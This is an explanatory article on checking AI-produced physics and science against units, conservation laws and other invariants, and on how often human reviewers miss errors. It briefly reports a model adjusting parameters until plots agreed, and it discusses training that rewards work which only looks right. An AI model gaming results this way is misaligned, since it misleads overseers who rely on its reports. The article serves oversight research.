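# Checking AI scientific reasoning against units, conservation laws and other physical invariants

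## What is an invariant check, and what does passing one show?

An invariant check tests an answer against an invariant, which is a condition that every correct answer to the problem must satisfy. For example, the two sides of an equation must have matching units, and the total energy of a closed system must stay constant. A program can compare an output with such a condition and return a pass, a flag or "undecided", and it doesn't need the right answer to do so. This matters for oversight because scientists now use language models for derivations, simulation code, data analysis and sometimes writing whole papers, and the people who have to judge that work seldom have the right answer.

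### The overseer's problem

In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation on the strong nuclear force. According to his account in *Vibe physics*, there was a professional-looking twenty-page draft with equations and plots after three days, but its central formula was wrong. The model had carried the formula over from a different physical system, and every later result depended on it. Schwartz had chosen a problem that an expert could do unaided, yet he did not notice the error at first and then needed hours to confirm it. Elsewhere the model had adjusted parameters until the plots agreed. Schwartz found some of the remaining bugs by asking the model for cross-checks that are standard in the field, such as testing whether a prediction stays the same when an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation changes.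 Each cross-check took the model about five minutes and exposed errors.

Models have improved a great deal since. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, and the best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of them right at an average cost under three dollars. But an expert had already worked out a checkable answer to each problem. Open research has no such answers, and expert answers can be unreliable. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Astra first scored near 90%. When the organisers then gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed to subtle errors in the solutions. Older tests had the same problem on a larger scale. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, describes an audit of physics benchmarks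 by a group from Yale and elsewhere. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the audit found a genuine physics error in 12 of 250 model answers that had been marked wrong.

So much depends on people's judgement, and a model's training may work against that judgement. In part of the training, people score or compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where people judge badly, this process selects for work that looks right to them, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and it gives no measured rates. It also counts physics among the fields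 where later experiments have corrected mistakes well. That is somewhat reassuring over decades, but less so for someone who must accept or reject a derivation this week.

Software testers have long had a version of this problem. They call any procedure that decides whether a program's output is acceptable an oracle, a term that dates to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that tools for generating test inputs have advanced much further than tools for judging the outputs, and that when no automatic oracle exists, the last resort is to have a person judge them. *Empirical Evaluation of Approaches to Testing Applications without Test Oracles* (2010) notes that many programs in scientific computing and simulation have no reliable oracle for arbitrary inputs. It lists substitutes, including writing the same algorithm several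 times independently and comparing the results. Schwartz did something similar by having two other models, GPT and Gemini, check Claude's calculations. Agreement among the three was a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms.

The program invariant is another substitute on that list. It gives a partial oracle, a procedure that can settle some cases but not others.

### Five kinds of invariant

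Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, name conservation laws, dimensional consistency, causality, symmetries and boundary conditions among the things a physical solution has to respect, and treat reasoning from limiting cases as a separate skill. For the purpose of checking, five groups are enough. A pendulum illustrates four of them. If it has length L, swings without friction and reaches an angle θ on each side, its period is, for moderate swings, close to

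T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is in radians.

| Kind of invariant | What must hold | An error that the check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Both sides have the same dimension, meaning the same powers of mass, length, time and so on | √(g/L) in place of √(L/g), which has the dimension of one over a time |
| Balances | A conserved total is the same before and after | A simulated pendulum that climbs a little higher on every swing |
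| Symmetries | A change that makes no physical difference makes no difference to the answer | θ/16 in place of θ²/16, which gives one period for a start on the left and another for a start on the right |
| Limiting cases | In a simple special case the general answer becomes the known one | 4π in place of 2π, which shows up as θ goes to zero |
| Field-specific conditions | Whatever else the theory of the subject requires | In quantum mechanics, a particle in a sealed box with a wave function that does not vanish at the walls |

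The groups overlap. For example, Schwartz's test with the arbitrary energy scale could go under symmetries or field-specific conditions, and it doesn't matter which.

Suppose a model writes θ²/8 where the formula for a pendulum's period should have θ²/16. The units match, because an angle in radians has no dimension. The formula gives the same period whether the pendulum starts on the left or the right, and it reduces to 2π√(L/g) as θ goes to zero. An energy-balance check returns "undecided", because the formula alone gives no energies to compare. The formula is still wrong, and it overstates the period by about 6% for a pendulum that swings 60 degrees to each side.

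An invariant is a condition that every correct answer must satisfy, so an answer that fails it is wrong. An answer that satisfies it may still be wrong, because many wrong answers satisfy it too. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct answer and sound if it accepts only correct answers; by these definitions, an ideal invariant check is complete but almost never sound.

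Real checks also fall short of the ideal on the first count, because a program can apply a sound condition incorrectly. The condition may not fit the problem. For example, a pendulum with friction should lose energy, so a balance check that ignores friction will flag a correct simulation. The program may also assume the wrong conventions. Theoretical physicists often choose units in which the speed of light equals 1, so they can correctly write that a particle's energy at rest equals its mass, but a checker built for metres and seconds will flag this as a mismatch. Every numerical check also needs a tolerance. A computer simulates a pendulum in small steps with rounded numbers, so its total energy is never exactly constant, and the residual, the amount by which the balance fails, is small but not zero. A tolerance tighter than the expected numerical error flags correct runs, and a very loose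 one misses real faults.

### What a pass and a flag are worth

An invented but plausible example shows how unequal the two results are. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30% are wrong. The check flags 40% of the wrong outputs (its recall) and 5% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Right outputs | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |

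Before the check, a given output has a 30% chance of being wrong. Of the 155 flagged outputs, 120 are wrong, so a flag raises that chance to about 77%. This figure is the check's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Of the 845 outputs that pass, 180 are still wrong, so a pass lowers the chance to about 21%.

The check flags 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of error by eight. A pass changes the odds much less, multiplying them by about 0.63 (60% divided by 95%). Eliminating false flags would hardly improve this, because 180 of the 880 outputs that passed would still be wrong, about 20%. Raising recall to 90% would reduce the chance of error after a pass to about 4%. Anyone who takes a pass from the check with 40% recall to mean "the physics is right" has false assurance, which is more confidence than the check justifies.

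Running more checks helps up to a point. If three checks had these same rates and their misses were independent, the chance of error after three passes would fall to about 10%, but about 14% of the right outputs would be flagged at least once. Independence is doubtful, though, because a wrong dimensionless factor will often pass the units, symmetry and limit checks, as the pendulum formula with the wrong coefficient did.

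Flags become less useful as models improve, because a larger share of them are false. At a 2% error rate, which Astra achieved on the physics problems, the same check flags 8 wrong outputs and 49 right ones out of 1,000, so about six flags in seven are false. Someone has to investigate each one. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a similar problem with a website that had used Claude Opus 5.5 to list 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. Experts quickly recognised many of the entries as the AI's own errors. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at the first entry, a complaint about a paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies evolves, and judged that the paper's wording was perhaps generous but was supported by evidence.

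That list came from a language model's reading of the papers, not from an invariant check. Another entry is an allegation that a method for simulating supernovae violates the exact momentum conservation claimed in the paper. Someone still has to assess that allegation, like any other model output. An invariant check would add up the momenta in a run and report the residual. It could still go wrong in the ways just described, but a reader can rerun the sum.

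### What a check adds to human review

Recall and precision describe a check working alone. In practice people also review the outputs, so the useful measure is incremental recall, which is the share of wrong outputs accepted by human reviewers that the check flags.

Return to the 300 wrong outputs and suppose that reviewers catch half of them, 150. The check, as before, flags 120 of the 300. If its misses are independent of the reviewers' misses, it flags 40% of the 150 they let through, which is 60, and together they catch 210, or 70%. If instead all 120 of its catches fall among the errors the reviewers had already found, the joint total stays at 150, or 50%, and the check has added nothing. At the other extreme it could flag 120 errors that every reviewer missed, for a total of 90%. The general relation is

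joint recall = h + (1 − h) × i,

where h is the reviewers' recall and i is the incremental recall. A check with a fixed recall of 40% can thus have an incremental recall anywhere between 0 and 80%, and a test of the check on its own gives no way of telling where in that range it sits.

If the check catches only errors that reviewers already catch, its false flags make it worse than useless. Assume for simplicity that reviewers accept all 700 right outputs. When the check and the reviewers miss errors independently, running the check on the accepted work yields 60 true flags and 35 false ones, which most overseers would gladly accept. When the check finds nothing new, the same run yields only the 35 false flags.

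It is unclear whether invariant checks catch many errors that human reviewers miss. Trained physicists look first for problems such as mismatched units or a simulated pendulum that gains energy, which suggests heavy overlap. But a program applies its test as strictly on page 40 as on page 1, and polished prose does not affect the result. Bowkis and colleagues argue, though not in support of invariant checks, that AI systems are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may overlook even when they are easy to correct. This also favours checks if such mistakes tend to break invariants, which would have to be tested. Schwartz's cross-checks did expose bugs that had survived repeated reading, but this was one expert's work on one project, with no count of what either method missed. A proper measurement would take outputs with known errors, perhaps planted by an experimenter,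 have people review them, and then run the check on whatever the reviewers accepted.

### Consistency checks for models that people cannot grade

The idea of catching an AI system's mistakes without knowing the answers appeared earlier outside physics. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could evaluate a model that surpasses them at a task, and proposed comparing the model's answers with one another. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the true chances are. Formally, each rule pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q among answers, such that whenever P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the true answers. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation alone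 doesn't show which. The method is a form of metamorphic testing, a software technique that checks relations between several runs of one program.

Researchers tried consistency checks on chess, forecasting and legal judgment. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, was consistent most of the time, but in 0.09% of 200,000 synthetic positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. In forecasting, they tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When it gave probabilities for an event and its opposite, the two added up to more than 120% or less than 80% in 10.9% of cases. Its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. In legal judgment, the older GPT-3.5-turbo switched from refusing bail to granting it for 78 of 1,560 suspects when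 the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Fluri and colleagues noted that one violation proves a mistake, but finding none does not mean there are none. (They call a check sound when every violation is a real mistake, which the testers above call completeness.) They also found an early sign that repairing one inconsistency at a time can make others worse. A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its negation cut strong negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

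They could not measure whether consistent models are more often right, because the events lay in the future. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions that had since resolved, and compared violations of ten logical rules with the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. The correlation depended heavily on the rule. For the conditional probability rule, it was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that governs "A or B", it was 0.14 and −0.24, so that check gave almost no information about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and they grant that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both consistency and accuracy. They also chose how large a violation counts as a failure, setting the threshold at the equivalent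 of giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

Two observations by Paleka and colleagues apply directly to physics. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, without any knowledge of the world, much as a simulation in which nothing moves conserves energy perfectly. When they built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers to remove inconsistencies, it did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

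Researchers have kept extending this line of work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), for example, applies self-consistency tests to ten models on general, medical and financial questions. The wider field is called scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

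## Which errors do human reviewers miss?

A check adds to human review only if it catches errors that reviewers miss. Most measurements of what reviewers miss come from medicine and psychology, not physics. In those fields, reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers have tested them on, including some contradictions that a short program could find.

### Planted errors in medical papers

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The journal sent them three papers, several months apart. Each paper described a real randomised trial of some way of organising clinical work. The researchers disguised the papers and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

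In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that the reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of about 30%. Part of the slight rise probably came from weaker reviewers dropping out. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

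Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning participants to a trial's groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, did this in a similar BMJ test with eight planted errors, listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller list on request. The journal never asked for one. But early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers who did not reject the papers had less reason to stop and found fewer errors. These reviewers matter most for oversight because their approval lets errors through.

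Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a full-day workshop and others received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, they found 2.96 major errors after the workshop and 3.14 after the package, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months later, the gap was smaller (3.18 and 3.37, compared with 2.71) and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials up to April 2022, but only one measured error detection. Reviewers in that trial found 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. Those figures and the number of reviewers (418) look like they come from the last round of the BMJ trial, so there is probably no second experiment to confirm its result.

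Adding reviewers would help more than training them better. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 66% of the errors. The real figure is lower because some errors are easier to find than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones.

An invariant check would not have caught biased randomisation, which leaves all totals and units correct. The BMJ's 30% detection rate is mostly for errors that call for judgement, and reviewers might catch a larger share of arithmetic errors.

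### Contradictions that readers overlook

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) tested readers on errors much closer to broken invariants. The readers looked for discrepancies, defined as statements or results that cannot both be true, in a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The report had been through peer review and, after complaints, a second statistical review.

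Many of the discrepancies were elementary. One table stated that 18.1% of the 200 untreated patients had a particular lesion, but each patient makes up 0.5% of the group, so the percentage must be a multiple of 0.5. Oxygen uptake fell from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres per minute, a change of −7, but the report gave the change as −29.3. The report also listed some patients as attending follow-up examinations after they had died or dropped out.

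Cole and colleagues asked 260 readers in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures, which contained 39. The readers found 4.7% of them on average, and 62% found none. Eighty-two percent missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy, a difference in heart function between the two groups at the start of the trial. Nobody noticed that the numbers implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure scale that runs from 1 to 4.

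Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes. Cole and colleagues also used only one report, which they picked because it contained so many discrepancies. But the median reader who was not a student also found none of the discrepancies, and people who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5%.

Inattention seems to be a large part of the problem. Only 30% of the readers later described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies, and many said they had looked at the conclusions or compared the two groups. People can find such errors given enough time, as Cole and colleagues did when they found 37 of the 39 through prolonged analysis. A program that tests whether a percentage is possible for a group of 200 can check every percentage in the report with very little computation. It would not detect the dead patients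 unless someone had also written a rule for that error.

A discrepancy can have an innocent cause. For example, if data are missing for a few patients, a percentage may refer to a smaller group than the one stated. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found that discrepancies were significantly more common in retracted reports, though many unretracted reports also contained them. So a correctly flagged number shows that something in the report is wrong, but not how much it matters.

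### Programs that redo the arithmetic

Psychologists have written software that checks for numerically impossible results and run it on papers that had already passed review. The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test checks whether a reported mean is possible given the sample size. If 20 people each rate something with a whole number, the total is a whole number and the mean is a multiple of 0.05, so it could be 3.45 but not 3.47.

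The power of the test depends on the size of the group. In a group of n people, where n is below 100, only about n of every 100 values are possible for a mean given to two decimal places. If a wrong mean is effectively a random value, the test has about an 80% chance of flagging it in a group of 20 and about a 20% chance in a group of 80. With 100 or more people, every value is possible, so the test can't detect any errors.

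The test's inventors tried it on 260 recent articles from leading journals. They could apply it to only 71, but 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles, received nine sets, and found a real reporting error in all nine. Three of the articles needed extensive corrections. This is good precision, but the sample is small and excludes the 12 articles whose authors did not send their data.

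A second program, statcheck, checks reported p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value can be calculated from two other numbers that papers report, the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program searches an article's text for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value from the other two numbers and flags any mismatch. A mismatch is classed as a gross inconsistency if the reported and recalculated p-values are on opposite sides of 0.05.

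Statcheck allows for rounding in the reported test statistic. For example, a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a paper that reports p < 0.05. But the unrounded statistic could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, so the p-value could be as low as 0.0498, and statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight major psychology journals and extracted 258,105 results. Half of the articles with extractable results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. Of all the p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which may mean that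 mistakes in an author's favour are more likely to survive. In other samples, the share of articles with at least one inconsistency was 63% (*Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*) and 39% (*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*).

These articles had passed peer review, so every true flag marks an error that reviewers let through. This is direct evidence that a check can add something to peer review. We can't calculate incremental recall from these flags, because nobody knows how many errors the articles contain in total.

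### The dispute over false alarms

Researchers disagree about how many of statcheck's flags are real errors. They often have to adjust a p-value upwards, for example because they ran many tests or their data violate an assumption of the method. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, pointed out that researchers customarily print the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom. The numbers then don't match, so statcheck flags a correct result. In one of Schmidt's own papers, it flagged 18 of the 86 results it could read. Four of the flags were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms.

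Worse, an author who forgets a necessary correction prints numbers that do match, and passes. The check can thus favour the worse analysis.

Nuijten and colleagues had acknowledged that statcheck does not handle corrections for multiple testing, but they thought this made little difference because they had found the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction, in only 0.3% of their articles. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of a personal collection of about 800 papers, though that collection covers a different mix of research. The developers' own comparison with 49 hand-checked articles gives a better idea of the problem's size, since 11 of statcheck's 56 flags were due to such corrections. Another 11 were p-values printed as .000, which the human checkers had let pass although a p-value cannot be exactly zero. Statcheck also read only 67.5% of the results, mainly because it skips tables and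 unusual formats.

In 2017 the developers published further validation data, which Schmidt, a critic of statcheck, used to calculate its overall rates. Among 1,120 results, statcheck correctly flagged 29 as inconsistent, wrongly flagged 19, and missed an estimated 27, which gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 52%. About 5% of the results were inconsistent, so a flag raised the chance of an inconsistency from 5% to 60%. The absence of a flag lowered it to about 2.5%, if results that the program could not read count as unflagged. A tool with these rates seems well worth running as long as someone looks at the flags.

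Some people treated statcheck's output as a verdict. A project ran statcheck on thousands of articles and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website known for exposing fraud, and the German Psychological Society asked for the incorrect entries to be deleted. Schmidt also describes researchers who boasted on Twitter of a "health certificate" because their papers had passed. That assurance is false, because a pass means only that three printed numbers agree with one another, not that the author chose the right test.

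The argument over statcheck has continued with *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024). *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) ran the program and then checked its output by hand, which is probably the right way to use it.

### Programmers and physical units

The programs described so far need only the printed text, but a unit check on computer code often needs a person to state the unit of each variable first. People find this hard. Ore, Elbaum, Detweiler and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, asked 71 programmers to choose physical units for variables in 20 pieces of code. They chose correctly 51% of the time, and each correct answer took 136 seconds on average. A correct suggestion raised their accuracy to 73%, but a wrong one reduced it to 28%.

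A programmer who cannot tell whether a variable holds metres or metres per second is unlikely to notice when the code adds one to the other. This suggests that human reviewers would often miss unit errors in code, though the evidence is indirect because the programmers were labelling variables, not looking for faults. The result also weakens the case for unit checks somewhat, because a check that relies on human labels inherits the mistakes in them. The effect of wrong suggestions is another reason for caution about having a language model propose labels for a person to approve.

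### Judging answers from ChatGPT

The errors discussed so far were made by people, but two studies from 2023 tested how well physics students judged answers from ChatGPT. Both are now dated. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 students with a background in physics four problems adapted from the Physics Olympiad and let them use ChatGPT 3.5. They chose problems that the model could not solve directly. Physicists judged about 22% of its answers correct, while the students gave a positive rating to 47% of those they rated.

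The students accepted 91% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones. The second figure seems to exclude answers they rated as neutral. If those are included, the published shares imply that the students accepted somewhat over a third of the wrong answers. With the help, they scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12, lower than the 1.83 scored by a comparison group of 12 students with a search engine.

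Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions*, showed 102 students in their first years of study four answers to each of three mechanics questions. The students believed ChatGPT had written all four, but one was a correct sample solution written by the researchers. The ChatGPT answers were all wrong, incomplete or misleading. For the two easier questions, the students clearly preferred the sample solution, and those who thought they knew the material well saw a larger difference between it and the ChatGPT answers.

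The hardest question was why scraps of paper gather in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. One ChatGPT answer attributed this to a "buoyancy effect". According to the study's abstract, students rated this answer as good as the sample solution, but in the detailed results they rated its language about the same and its accuracy significantly lower, although it came closer to the sample solution than any other ChatGPT answer. Students' self-rated knowledge made almost no difference here. Across the questions, answers that students found well written also tended to get higher marks for accuracy, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60.

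An invariant check would not have helped with the paper scraps question. The wrong answers contain no equations or numbers, so a check on units or balances would have had nothing to test and would have returned "undecided".

Models now get nearly all questions of this difficulty right. It is much less clear how often experts miss the errors that remain, and neither Schwartz's oversight nor the slips in the *TheoPhysEval* solutions give a rate.

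### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared the errors that human reviewers and an invariant check catch in the same AI outputs. Researchers have had people audit the claims that a checker flagged, which measures the checker's precision but not whether those people would have found the errors without the flags.

A trial in medicine offers fairly close evidence, though it compared two kinds of human review. Early-career researchers using a tool that took them through a reporting standard for clinical trials item by item detected 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the usual peer review detected 20%. They also caught 61% of the cases in which a trial had switched its main outcome, against 11%. However, they raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 39% of the properly reported items, against 23% for the usual review, and 23% of the trials with no switch,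 against 2%. Asking narrow questions about every paper found many problems that general reading had missed. This is encouraging for invariant checks, which also test every output on narrow points, but the people in the trial were still using judgement and the items were not invariants.

Statcheck and GRIM catch arithmetic errors in psychology papers that human reviewers miss, but these results may well overstate how many additional errors automated checks would catch in physics. Few reviewers of a psychology paper are likely to recompute its p-values, so the errors they catch overlap little with those the program catches. Physicists do check units and limiting cases, so the overlap could be much larger in physics.

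AI may also make different errors than people do. Schmidt traced the five true mistakes in two flagged papers to typing errors, which are probably rare when a language model writes both the analysis code and the text. Using a formula from a different physical system, like the one Schwartz overlooked, is another kind of mistake, and such a formula may well have the right units.

The BMJ's method of planting errors would need a change before anyone used it to compare people with invariant checks, because the choice of errors largely decides the result. A check would look nearly perfect if the planted errors were mismatched units and useless if they were wrong dimensionless factors. The errors would have to be ones that current models make, in roughly the same proportions.

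## How do unit checks work, and what slips past them?

Only physical quantities of the same kind can be added or compared. Joseph Fourier pointed this out two centuries ago, and programmers have been building the rule into software since the 1970s (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*). A program can apply the rule to a long derivation in well under a second, but many wrong formulas satisfy it.

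### The algorithm

The program first writes each dimension as a vector, a list of exponents. With mass, length and time as the base dimensions, in that order, a length is (0, 1, 0), a speed is (0, 1, −1) and a force is (1, 1, −2). The international system has four more base dimensions: electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. The program then works through the formula from the inside out, using four rules:

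- To multiply two quantities, add their vectors, and to divide them, subtract.
- To raise a quantity to a power, multiply its vector by that power. A square root therefore halves the vector.
- To add, subtract, compare or equate two quantities, require equal vectors.
- For a logarithm, an exponential or a sine, require an argument with the vector (0, 0, 0), which means a dimensionless one.

The fourth rule follows from the third. The exponential of x equals the sum 1 + x + x²/2 + …, so if x were a length, the sum would add a plain number to a length and an area.

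For example, in the pendulum formula, the length L has the vector (0, 1, 0) and g, an acceleration, has (0, 1, −2). Dividing L by g gives (0, 0, 2), and taking the square root gives (0, 0, 1), which is a time. The number 2π has no dimension, so it doesn't change the vector.

| Formula for the period | Vector of the result | Check | Is the formula right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g) | (0, 0, 1) | Pass | Yes, for small swings |
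| 2π√(g/L) | (0, 0, −1) | Flag | No |
| 2πL/g | (0, 0, 2) | Flag | No |
| 2π√(mL/g), with m the mass of the bob | (½, 0, 1) | Flag | No |
| π√(L/g) | (0, 0, 1) | Pass | No, half the true period |
| −2π√(L/g) | (0, 0, 1) | Pass | No, a negative time |

A unit check flags every formula that combines length L, gravitational acceleration g and mass m in the wrong powers. It misses a wrong numerical factor or a wrong sign because neither changes the formula's units.

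A check can also flag correct work if its rules are too strict. If p₁ and p₂ are pressures, ln p₂ − ln p₁ is a valid way to write ln(p₂/p₁), but the fourth rule flags each logarithm separately. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) describes a program that looks for equations that fit data and allows fractional powers only of dimensionless quantities. That rule would flag the correct pendulum formula, because it takes the square root of L/g, which has a dimension. The program avoids this by first rescaling all its variables to be dimensionless. It discards 71.3% of candidate expressions before evaluating them, mostly through such unit rules.

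When a formula contains a constant whose dimension nobody has stated, a program can treat the exponents of that dimension as unknowns. Every rule is a linear equation in the exponents, so the program can solve the whole system exactly in one pass, as *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) points out. But each unlabelled constant can hide an error. If the force of a spring is F = −kx and the program may choose any dimension for k, it will also accept F = −kx², with a different dimension for k.

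### What the Buckingham Pi theorem leaves open

A theorem that Edgar Buckingham published in 1914 shows how much a unit check leaves undetermined. Suppose a problem involves p quantities. Write their vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix D. The rank of D is the number of independent conditions that the units impose. The quantities can then be combined into

n = p − rank(D)

independent dimensionless groups, and any law that relates the quantities can be written as a relation among those groups. The units say nothing about what that relation is.

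The pendulum has five quantities: the period T, the length L, gravity g, the mass m and the angle θ. The rank is 3, so there are two groups. To find them, look for exponents that make every dimension cancel. Only m contains mass, so m can't appear in either group. The remaining conditions give T√(g/L) as one group, and the angle, which is already dimensionless, is the other. The period must therefore have the form

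T = √(L/g) × Φ(θ),

where Φ can be any function at all. The true Φ is close to 2π(1 + θ²/16) for moderate swings, but a unit check accepts 2π(1 + θ²/8), π, or 17 times the exponential of θ.

This is a strong result for the pendulum, because only one unknown function of one variable remains. In other problems, much more remains undetermined. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) analyses ten physical systems, mostly in fluid mechanics, including friction in a rough pipe. This friction depends on two dimensionless groups: the Reynolds number Re, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and the roughness of the wall relative to the pipe's diameter. For smooth, slow flow, the friction factor is 64/Re. Some engineers use another friction factor that is four times smaller, so it is easy to write 16/Re by mistake. A unit check would not catch this error, because any function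 of the two groups passes.

Another of the systems is the drag on a rough surface, which Cheng and colleagues describe by seven statistics of the surface's shape. Three are lengths and four are dimensionless, so the rank is 1 and there are six dimensionless groups. A unit check on a proposed formula tests only that the lengths cancel. Engineers have long struggled to predict this drag, and the check barely helps them tell a good formula from a bad one.

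An overseer can calculate n before running a check to see how informative a pass would be. A pass leaves only a few functions or constants in the formula unknown if n is small, but it means very little if n is close to p.

### Different quantities with the same dimension

Torque and energy are both a force times a distance, so both have the vector (1, 2, −2). Pushing with 10 newtons on a spanner, 0.2 metres from the bolt, gives a torque of 2 newton-metres. Lifting a weight of 10 newtons by 0.2 metres takes 2 joules of energy. Adding the two makes no physical sense, but the check allows it. The same problem affects any formula in which several quantities share the same units. Cheng and colleagues' analysis of air flowing along a surface uses three different measures of the thickness of the slow layer next to it. All three are lengths, so the check wouldn't catch a model swapping them.

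Dimensional checks miss errors in angle units because a radian is a length of arc divided by a radius, which makes it dimensionless. If a program applies the pendulum correction factor 1 + θ²/16 to an angle of 60 degrees without converting it to radians, it multiplies the period by 226. For a one-metre pendulum, it gives a period of more than seven minutes instead of about two seconds. Dimensional checks also miss the factor of 2π introduced by confusing a frequency in cycles per second with one in radians per second.

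One remedy is to make angle a base dimension. Bobbin and colleagues' software allows new base dimensions, such as currency. With angle added, torque would be energy per radian, and the check could distinguish it from energy. But the check would also flag some correct formulas. The factor 1 + θ²/16, for example, would add a plain number to the square of an angle, so someone would have to rewrite it or grant an exception.

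Natural units, which set the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ to 1, are a more serious problem for theoretical physics. Lengths and times then have the same dimension, and masses have its inverse. A single power of energy replaces the separate exponents of mass, length and time, so the check tests one condition instead of three. For example, a particle moving at speed v for a time t covers a distance vt. In metres and seconds, a check flags the wrong formula v²t because it has the dimension of area divided by time. In natural units speed is dimensionless, so v²t passes, even though it gives a distance ten times too short for a particle at a tenth of the speed of light.

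Putting c and ħ back afterwards doesn't recover the lost conditions. Whenever two terms have the same power of energy, some combination of c and ħ makes their full dimension vectors match, so a program that restores the constants will turn v²t into v²t/c and report no error. Setting c and ħ to 1 lowers the rank of the dimensional matrix in Buckingham's theorem by up to two and raises the number of independent dimensionless groups by the same amount. If the gravitational constant is also set to 1, every quantity is dimensionless and the check can't flag anything.

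### Unit libraries and compilers

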